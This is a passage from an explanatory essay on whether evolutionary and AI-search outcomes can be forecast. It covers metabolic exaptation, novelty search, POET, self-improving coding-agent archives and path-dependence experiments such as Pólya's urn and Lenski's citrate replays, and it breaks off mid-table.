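These abilities arise without being selected for because different foods share most of the reactions that turn them into a cell's building blocks. Suppose a network turns food A into B, B into C, and C into building blocks. Selection for living on A then also preserves everything the network needs to live on B, provided that B can get into the cell. Real metabolism has many branches and detours, so a reaction preserved for one purpose can often complete a route from a food the network has never been exposed to. Networks with more reactions had more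 of these abilities.

The result comes from a computer model, which assumes that every food can enter the cell. A cell that lacks the necessary transport proteins will be able to use fewer foods than in the model. Some laboratory evidence does support the result. When researchers evolved the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* to grow better on the sugar xylose, it also became able to use arabinose, which its ancestors could not.

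The number of hidden abilities is easier to predict than their identity. Someone who knows only that a network can live on glucose can expect it to live on about five other foods, but the five differ from network to network. Foods chemically similar to the original food are more likely to be among them. Foods that are fewer reactions away from the original are also somewhat more likely, though the relationship is noisy (a correlation of −0.42). Someone who has the full list of reactions can compute which foods the network can live on, as Barve and Wagner did.

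Hidden abilities can also lead to more complicated ones. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* examined 538 pairs of reactions that a network must gain together to benefit in some environment. In 40% of the pairs, one reaction alone was enough for growth in at least one of 321 other environments. A population that passed through that environment first could acquire the pair one reaction at a time. The first reaction would then be a stepping stone, an intermediate product that leads to a different one later.

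### Can anyone list the possible uses?

Both metabolic studies defined the possible uses in advance, as growth on particular foods. Stuart Kauffman argues that this cannot work for evolution as a whole, which he considers "unprestatable", meaning that its possibilities cannot be stated in advance. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) develops the argument by comparing evolution with physics.

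A physicist who wants to predict a planet's path first chooses a phase space, the set of all states the planet could be in. Each state is a position and a momentum, and the law of motion picks out one path through the space. Longo and colleagues argue that evolution has no such fixed space:

- Selection acts on what an organism's parts do for it in its surroundings, so these functions are the quantities that a law of evolution would have to describe.
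- The possible uses of any part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no algorithm can list them.
- Selection reveals which uses matter only after the event.
- Nobody can therefore write down the right quantities in advance, and without them there can be no law that determines the path.

Longo and colleagues give the example of the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish after water got into some of those lungs and left a sac containing both air and water. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. They use the term "enablement" for the way the bladder would make this evolution possible without causing it.

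The second step of the argument is the weakest. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every possible reuse of a human trait over the next three million years, and they expect everyone to answer no. That is a good reason to think nobody can do it now, but it doesn't prove that no algorithm could. They also calculate that the universe is far too young to have made every possible protein of 200 amino acids, but a short program could list them all, given enough time. The hard part is to say what each would be good for in every possible setting. Palessandro's proof shows that this kind of relevance can be undecidable in an infinite system designed for the proof, which is a much weaker result than showing it for living things.

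Physics also limits which uses can succeed. An eye needs some way to focus light to form a sharp image, and octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar camera-like eyes. Longo and colleagues mention this case and accept that scientists can propose a space of possibilities "locally".

Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, constructed such a local space. They considered every possible subset of a set of 51 reactions, about 10¹⁵ subsets, and predicted which could live on each of ten carbon sources. Each source is either usable or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of abilities. This list is complete, but only for one kind of use. Some enzymes later became crystallins, the proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye, and a list of usable carbon sources cannot include that use,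 however many metabolisms it covers.

A forecaster might manage without a complete list of possible uses by counting how often new uses appeared in the past, assuming that the rate will continue, and giving a probability to "something I haven't thought of". Longo and colleagues discuss a similar problem in physics, a gas in which the number of particles varies. Physicists can handle it because they know what properties any extra particle will have. A forecaster doesn't know this about a new biological use, so they may be able to estimate how many new uses to expect, but not what effects those uses will have.

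The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim than the original. Over long periods, any list of future uses is likely to be incomplete, and nobody knows a general method for completing it. This is a serious problem for forecasting what kinds of product will appear, because the possible kinds must be named in advance. It is a smaller problem for forecasts of rates, forecasts over short periods, or forecasts of a single function such as growth on known foods. Proving that no law of evolution is possible would require showing that future uses cannot be listed even in principle.

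### Preparing for situations nobody listed

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they cannot. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that machine learning deals almost entirely with risk. Researchers typically collect the situations they expect, train a system on them and release it into a world that keeps changing. The paper calls this "anticipate-and-train".

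A system trained in this way may treat something new as a blend of familiar things. Suppose it has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps, and is then given an unknown species whose cap measurements are close to those of edible ones. It may class the mushroom as safe, although the sensible choice is to leave an unknown mushroom alone. Even a system that recognises the species as new still needs a way to choose a response.

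Evolution works differently, by "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing varied ways of living, and unexpected events remove those that fail. The survivors can be surprisingly robust. Zebra mussels had not evolved in the Great Lakes, but they spread rapidly there after arriving from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s.

The mussels are weak evidence about how robust evolved organisms usually are, because ships presumably carried many other species that died on arrival. The paper's examples of AI failures are from early 2025 or before, and Lehman and colleagues themselves call such failures "a moving target". Their point about training does not depend on any particular failure, but it matters less in practice if wider training leaves fewer situations unanticipated. Diversify-and-filter also involves many failures. Life as a whole has survived every shock so far, but most species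 have gone extinct. A company that gives one AI system to millions of people can't dismiss a serious failure as one failed attempt among many.

### Research as a selection process

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which Joel Lehman also co-authored, applies exaptation to AI research. It treats research as a selection process in which ideas survive if people can publish them and get funding for them. In AI, publication and funding depend heavily on benchmarks, shared tests that give every method a comparable score. An idea that will be valuable later may score badly now and disappear before anyone finds its use. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax".

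They give several examples of successful reuse:

- Engineers developed graphics processors to draw images quickly. The same hardware later made it practical to train large neural networks.
- U-Net, a neural network design from 2015, was for marking out structures in biomedical images. By 2020 researchers were using it in systems that generate images by removing noise step by step.
- Attention, a method for weighting the most relevant parts of an input, came from work on machine translation. It became central to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and then helped AlphaFold2 to predict the structures of proteins.

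These cases show that reuse has mattered greatly in AI, but they are poor evidence that benchmarks prevent it. All three inventions already had a use. People bought graphics processors for graphics, just as feathers were useful for warmth. If benchmarks do prevent reuse, they should mainly affect ideas that have no current use. A biological trait without a function can persist as a by-product of growth, but an idea without a use needs continued funding.

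Neural networks around 2000 fit the claim better. A rival method, the support vector machine, outperformed them on the benchmarks of the time, and much of the field moved to it. The LSTM, a type of neural network introduced in 1997, gained citations slowly for years and later powered voice assistants.

Translation is harder to interpret. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues grant that benchmarks "eventually validated" the neural approach, and criticize the benchmarks only for delaying it. But neural translation also needed faster computers, more data and better training methods. If it worked badly in 1997, its low scores were accurate, and it is unclear how much sooner it would have succeeded with more support.

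All of these examples were also chosen in hindsight. Lotfi and colleagues concede that every idea they cite eventually succeeded and that nobody can observe what would have happened to the ones that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't establish how much effort to put into keeping it. That depends on how many unpromising ideas later become useful and how many never do. Lotfi and colleagues also cite a finding that the range of topics in AI research has stagnated, though they accept that computing costs and the influence of industry are partly responsible.

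They expect the tax to be highest in AI safety research, because people do not yet agree on what a good score should measure. Their remedies include judging papers under several scoring systems, so that a very original paper could be accepted without winning a benchmark. They would also support exploratory work for a limited time and track what became of it. If the tracking included failures, it would begin to supply the missing count.

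## Why current performance is a poor guide to later success

Researchers who drop ideas with low benchmark scores assume that an idea's current score indicates what it will lead to. Most search algorithms rely on the same assumption when they build on whatever scores best now. This works if each stepping stone to a goal scores higher than the last. A problem is called deceptive if the stepping stones score badly.

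Suppose two robots have to reach a charger just behind a wall, and the only way round the wall starts with a long drive in the opposite direction. The first robot drives straight at the wall and stops a metre from the charger. The second has learned the first half of the route and stops 20 metres away. A search that rewards closeness to the charger will copy the first robot and delete the second, although the second needs fewer changes to succeed. A forecaster who ranked the robots by closeness would also favour the wrong one.

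### Novelty search

In 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed leaving the goal out of selection altogether, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run each individual and describe its behaviour with a few numbers.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
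3. Calculate the individual's novelty, which is its average distance to those k neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ_i dist(x, μ_i), where μ_i is the i-th nearest.
4. Let the most novel individuals reproduce with mutations, and add any whose novelty exceeds a threshold to the archive.

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances 2, 4 and 9, the novelty is 5. The archive stops the search from going back to old behaviours and counting them as new.

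Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two mazes. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped, and set k to 15. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, and with one that chose parents at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

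| Parents chosen for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Scoring robots by their closeness to the goal helped in the medium maze, although it required about three times as many robots as novelty search. In the hard maze, it worked no better than ignoring the score.

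Novelty search succeeded partly because the mazes suited it. Walls limited the places where a robot could stop, and one of those places was the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, robots could keep being novel by wandering further away. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Doncieux and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Novelty Search* that the algorithm eventually spreads individuals about evenly over the possible behaviours, which works well for finding a goal in a small space of behaviours but is very slow in a large one.

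Most later algorithms brought back some measure of quality. MAP-Elites, for example, keeps the best individual of each kind. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in full in 2021, stores promising situations in a video game and returns to them to explore further. It did well on games where the score gives little guidance early on.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images. A visitor picked the most appealing pictures from a small set, and the site generated mutated offspring from them. A small neural network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a brightness. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue breeding. The paper *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how this produced recognizable animals, faces and vehicles, usually from ancestors that looked like something else. The best-known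 example is a car descended from an alien face. The face's eyes became the car's wheels, which is a kind of exaptation.

The alien face did not look like a car, so someone selecting images for their resemblance to a car would not have picked it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this kind of selection by using published Picbreeder images as targets. Their program evolved the same type of network as Picbreeder and rewarded similarity to the target. It often failed to reproduce the target even after 30,000 generations, far more than Picbreeder's visitors had needed, and the networks that came close were more complicated than the originals.

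Objective-driven search can still reach some of these images. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks to draw three Picbreeder images, including a skull. Gradient descent is a standard method that calculates how each connection in a network affects the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. The trained networks reproduced the images almost perfectly. Whether a target is deceptive therefore depends on the search method as well as the target.

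Kumar and colleagues then looked inside the networks. In Picbreeder's skull network, the internal patterns shared the skull's left-right symmetry, and changing a single connection could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, the internal patterns were an irregular patchwork, and changing one connection usually distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. The two networks would receive almost the same score for similarity to the skull, but Picbreeder's is a much better starting point for drawing other skulls.

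The comparison covers only three images and very small networks. Picbreeder's networks also differ from the others in more than the lack of a target, because they started simple and grew through mutation. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large AI models have similar internal disorder.

### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let tasks evolve together with the agents that solve them. Their system, POET, kept up to 20 pairs, each with an obstacle course and a simulated two-legged walker. It repeatedly trained each walker on its own course and mutated some courses to create new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. It also regularly tested walkers on other pairs' courses and replaced a course's current walker if one from another pair did better.

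These transfers helped walkers out of dead ends. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into an inefficient gait with one knee near the ground. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand more upright to get over them. POET then moved the improved walker back to the flat course, where it did better than the original and improved further with training. More training on the flat course alone had not produced the more upright gait.

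Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours mattered by training new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had solved. On three of these courses, the best directly trained walkers scored below 40, while success required 230. A third method, which moved from an easy course to the target in small, direct steps, solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

The test favours POET in one respect, because POET chose the problems. It may have created other courses that it never solved, and nobody can give it a particular course and expect a solution. The test shows that some solutions are easier to reach through other tasks, but a forecaster would still not know which tasks. Enhanced POET (2020) extended the method to a wider range of courses, and later systems such as OMNI-EPIC (2025) use language models to write new environments as code.

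### Agents that rewrite themselves

Newer systems keep an archive of AI agents that write code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a surrounding program that supplies its tools, instructions and workflow. The model stays fixed, but the agent can edit the program. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent creates a new agent by editing its own code, usually in response to one of its failures. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low.

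After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

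This is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because the scores are noisy and some dips may not be real. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs and estimated that measurement noise alone could give the differences between parent and child scores a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which never got above about 23% on SWE-bench. But this version always continued from the newest working agent, however badly it scored, so it lacked selection as well as an archive. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether keeping an archive is better than continuing from the best agent so far.

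### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question this. They propose to judge an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. If the search finally picks the best agent in the clade, an agent's clade-metaproductivity is

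CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, the maximum is over a and all the descendants it will have when the search ends, and E is the average over the ways the search could go. In words, it is the score we should expect from the best member of the family.

The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected long-term success. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, anyone who knew every agent's exact CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. CMP depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system estimates it as the share of all tests that the agent and its existing descendants have passed.

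Suppose agent A has passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants have passed 18 of 60, while agent B has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants have passed 36 of 60. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%. But the clade estimate, which pools an agent's results with those of its descendants, is 55% for B (44/80) and 37.5% for A (30/80), so B is the more promising parent.

The system chooses each parent partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. An agent whose family has had few tests has a wide distribution, so it can still be chosen even if its estimate is low. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. A separate rule decides when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one. The number of agents grows roughly as N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so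 far, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues tested whether scores predict potential, using the finished family trees of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far. They recorded the best score among each agent's descendants. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, they correlated this with the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, they correlated it with the clade estimate, leaving out the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict.

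| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests behind the prediction. A correlation of 0.29 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 8% of the variance in its best descendant's score, while 0.78 corresponds to about 61%.

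The gap is large, but the comparison has several problems. Each correlation comes from a different system's tree. Without the weights, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44 (though on Polyglot it rises to 0.87). A family with many members also has more chances to include a high scorer, so the measured potential depends partly on how often the system selected that family. The correlations also use complete trees, so they show that some branches of a family predict how well its best branch did, which is easier than predicting descendants before they exist. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score.

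A better test of the estimate is whether it leads to better agents. After 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40%. On Polyglot, their best agents solved 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, up from 20.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only about two tasks on each benchmark, and SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. The difference in computing time was clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of this difference came from running many tests and modifications in parallel. In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

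### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Coding is a special case because an agent that edits its own program is doing a coding task. An agent that grades mathematics or reviews papers could become excellent at that work without getting better at changing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each agent into a part that does the task and a part that modifies the whole program, including itself.

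Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether agents with the same score can have different potential. They evolved agents on paper review and on designing rewards for robots, then picked the ones whose descendants had improved the most within a few steps. They moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, where both the evolved agents and the original, unevolved agent scored zero at first. The researchers then froze the part of each agent that makes modifications and had it produce 50 new versions of the part that does the task. The evolved agents reached a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original agent stayed at zero.

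Most of the benefit came from the modifying part. Transferring only that part produced a median gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that does the task. The evolved modifying parts had acquired a memory and a record of which changes had helped, neither of which a grading score could measure.

The zeros exaggerate the contrast, because the original agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format rather than by grading badly. The head start also mattered less over 200 steps than over 50. When the modifying part could change too, the evolved agents reached 0.64 after 200 steps and the original agent reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

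A later agent isn't always better at making improvements, either. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a 2026 review of the evidence for self-improving AI, describes an experiment in which an agent discovered by search and one built by people each tried to improve the same starting program. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the experimenters called inconclusive.

Potential also depends on how the search makes its changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept the clade-based choice of parents but gave agents more evidence for each edit. An agent might compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage, instead of seeing a single failure. The new method and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agent, and both had 200 tests. On Polyglot, the agent improved from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine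 and to 93.2% with the new method. On SWE-bench, it improved from 68.3% to 73.3% and 78.3%, respectively.

A forecaster who knew everything about the starting agent would still have needed to know how the search would edit it. (The exact gains are uncertain, since cost limited the number of independent runs. A version of the new method without the comparisons between lineages reached only 74.6% on Polyglot, less than the older system.)

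### What a score does predict

A score can predict the next generation's performance well but become a poor guide over several generations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, Rong He found that an agent that scored 10 points higher than another had children that scored about 6.5 points higher on average. If the lead shrank by the same proportion each generation, only about one point would remain after five generations. The real decline is probably slower, because part of the first drop comes from noise in the parents' scores, and that part doesn't recur each generation.

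However, high-scoring agents did not make better edits. The change in score from parent to child was, if anything, slightly smaller when the parent was better. Someone who wants a good agent in the next generation should therefore start from a good one, but shouldn't expect it to improve faster than the others.

Selecting agents by score can also raise performance a lot without identifying which agents have the most potential. Rong He simulated the Darwin Gödel Machine with edits that were as likely to help as to harm and had no effect on average. With the system's own rules for choosing parents, the best score in a typical simulated run was 51%, close to the 50% in the real run. The simulation used the real runs to set the size of the edits' effects and the amount of noise, so the match is not independent evidence. But the simulation shows that the rise to 50% could have happened without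 agents becoming better at improving themselves.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores identify which agent will improve most when modified. They took four groups of four evolved agents, had every agent produce three modified versions in the same way, and measured the average gain over the parent. Picking at random would find the best parent 25% of the time. Existing selection rules, which rely on scores, found it 60% and 56% of the time in the two groups tested on coding, but only 18% and 9% of the time in the two tested on banking tasks.

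The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average gain in any of the four groups. That would happen 32% of the time even if scores were unrelated to potential, so it is weak evidence that high scorers are bad parents. High scorers also have less room to improve, and some were probably just lucky when tested. The difference between coding and banking is more informative. It fits the idea that a score is a better guide to potential when the task resembles self-modification, although there were only two groups of each kind.

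Forecasts can also focus on a proposed change instead of the parent. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) trains a model to predict how modifications will turn out and uses its predictions to guide coding agents. Over 40 generations, the new agents solved a median of 29.5% of ten preliminary tasks, compared with 17.0% for Hyperagents. Part of that gain could have come from letting agents revise their drafts, but when both systems revised every draft once, the one with predictions still scored higher, at 36.5% compared with 29.25%. These predictions are useful for one modification at a time, a much shorter range than the whole future of a clade.

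## Path dependence and the experiments that measure it

Two coding agents with the same score can develop very differently if their histories have left them with different code. In a path-dependent process, the order of earlier events affects what happens later, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the outcome the starting point determines and how soon later events determine the rest. Both can be calculated exactly for a simple game with coloured balls, but in evolution researchers have to measure them, usually by restarting a population many times from a saved point.

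### Pólya's urn

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. The game is named after the mathematician George Pólya.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, a particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n.

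In a long game, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At the start, the best forecast of the final share is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The early draws make the final share much more predictable. When the urn holds N balls and a share s of them is red, the best forecast is s, with a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/(N + 1)). That standard deviation is 0.14 with 7 red balls among 10, and about 0.05 with 70 among 100.

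Each draw also matters less than the one before. Drawing a red ball first raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. When 70 of the urn's 100 balls are red, drawing another red raises the expected share only from 70% to 70.3%.

A random process need not be path-dependent. Suppose the player adds a ball of the opposite colour instead. The colour that is ahead is drawn more often, which adds more balls of the other colour. This corrects early accidents, which the first game amplifies, so the share of red approaches one half from any start. The draws are still random, but one half is now an attractor, so a forecast made at the start works well.

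### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this kind of amplification in markets. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because users can share spare parts and expertise. In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. Each kind has a natural preference for a different technology.

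Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A by just under 10 points, the other half prefer B by the same amount, and every earlier buyer adds one point to a technology's value. At first all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random. Once either technology leads by 10, even buyers who naturally prefer the other one choose the leader. Its lead can then only grow, which economists call lock-in.

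With these numbers, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of five raises that to 75%. Lock-in takes 100 buyers on average. A forecaster at the start therefore cannot tell which technology will win, but can predict that only one will and roughly how long the contest will last. Arthur also showed that the winner may not be the technology that would have served everyone best in the long run, because early buyers choose whichever is more valuable to them at the time.

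The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout succeeded because of early accidents in the typewriter business. It then persisted because typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought machines most typists could use. David cited US Navy experiments in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, was so efficient that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

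Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They argued that the Navy had controlled its experiments poorly and that Dvorak, who stood to gain from his patent, may have been involved in them. They gave more weight to a controlled government study from 1956, which found no benefit in retraining QWERTY typists on the Dvorak layout.

Their criticism matters a great deal for the claim that markets lock in to inferior products, but less for prediction. If several layouts were about equally good, accidents could more easily have decided which one won. A forecaster would want to know how often QWERTY would win if the typewriter market could start again, but can't estimate that from a market that ran only once.

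### The same songs in parallel markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran eight copies of an online music market. The 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were in one of the eight copies, called "worlds", and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and then developed separately.

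The participants who chose independently provided a measure of each song's quality, or at least its appeal to this audience. The eight worlds showed how much each song's success varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between pairs of worlds. Information about the song could not remove this part of the uncertainty, because the song was the same in every world.

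Social influence made success more unequal and less predictable, and stronger influence increased both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others, so knowing every song's quality would have helped a forecaster little with most of them. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

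Salganik and Watts (2009) obtained similar results with participants who differed considerably in their demographics, behaviour and preferences. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, though the best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. These markets had no advertising, famous performers or prices, so the effects may differ in size in the real music business.

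### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past, erasing everything afterwards and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". He thought nobody could perform the experiment.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different experiments, one that restarts life from exactly the same conditions and one that first changes a small detail. The two can give different results. A chaotic system, for instance, would repeat itself only in the first experiment. In Pólya's urn, runs differ even from an identical start.

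Evolution can resemble the urn because mutations arise by chance and often interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones in any important way. But if mutation B helps only bacteria that already have mutation A, a population that happens to miss A will probably miss B too.

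Evolution can still be predictable despite such dependence. If A arises in nearly every population, B will usually follow, and a forecaster can predict both. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports an experiment in which mutations whose benefit depended on earlier ones were common, yet the populations still evolved in very similar ways.

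Biologists have performed Gould's experiment on a small scale with microbes, which reproduce quickly and can survive for years in a freezer. Blount and colleagues distinguish three designs:

- In a *parallel replay*, identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions.
- In an *analytic replay*, researchers revive frozen samples from several points in one population's past and let each evolve again, to find out when a particular outcome became more or less likely.
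- In a *historical difference experiment*, populations first evolve separately and then move to a shared new environment, where researchers can see whether their different pasts still matter.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold before the next transfer. They freeze a sample every 500 generations.

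In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues ran a historical difference experiment with these bacteria. They took one clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. This design separates the effects of adaptation, history and chance. Adaptation appears as a change in the average of all the populations, history as differences between populations with different founding clones, and chance as differences between populations with the same founding clone.

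In an invented example, two clones have fitness 0.7 and 1.1 on maltose. After 1,000 generations, three populations descended from the first clone have fitness 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21, and three descended from the second have 1.22, 1.23 and 1.24. Adaptation has raised the average from 0.9 to about 1.2. The gap due to history has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.03, and chance accounts for differences of about 0.01 between populations descended from the same clone.

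The real fitness values followed much the same pattern. The clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants quickly converged. History and chance had a much more lasting influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. Someone who knew only the new environment could therefore have predicted fitness fairly well but not cell size.

Selection does not always remove the effects of history so completely. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Fourteen of the studies used some form of historical difference experiment. They concluded that populations converge less when they have been separated for longer or have lived in more different environments. Some replicates that start out the same also diverge sharply. For example, five populations of algae that evolved with extra carbon dioxide adapted in two very different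 ways.

History can also make evolution more predictable. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes a study by Yedid and Bell in which digital organisms with no previous history reached a wide variety of end states, even in a very simple environment. The range narrowed as the organisms accumulated history, just as it does in Pólya's urn.

### Citrate

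The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell but normally cannot take it up when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations evolved a way to use the citrate, although each had produced billions of mutations.

In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. Earlier cases had come from contamination, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later, it turned cloudy again. The bacteria had evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and about 1% of the cells in the frozen sample already had this ability. Blount later traced the first citrate users to around generation 31,500.

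The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the final step more likely in this population. The second explanation is an example of potentiation, a change in the probability that a given outcome will evolve from a given point in a population's history. Replays from late samples should succeed more often than replays from early ones if potentiation was necessary, and equally often if a single rare mutation was enough.

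Blount, Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. In their first experiment, 72 populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food, and waited for 59 and 45 days. The third experiment alone tested about 40 trillion cells. Cultures that produced citrate users were distributed as follows, by the age of the bacteria that founded them:

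| Founders taken from | Evolving populations | First set of plates | Second set of plates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
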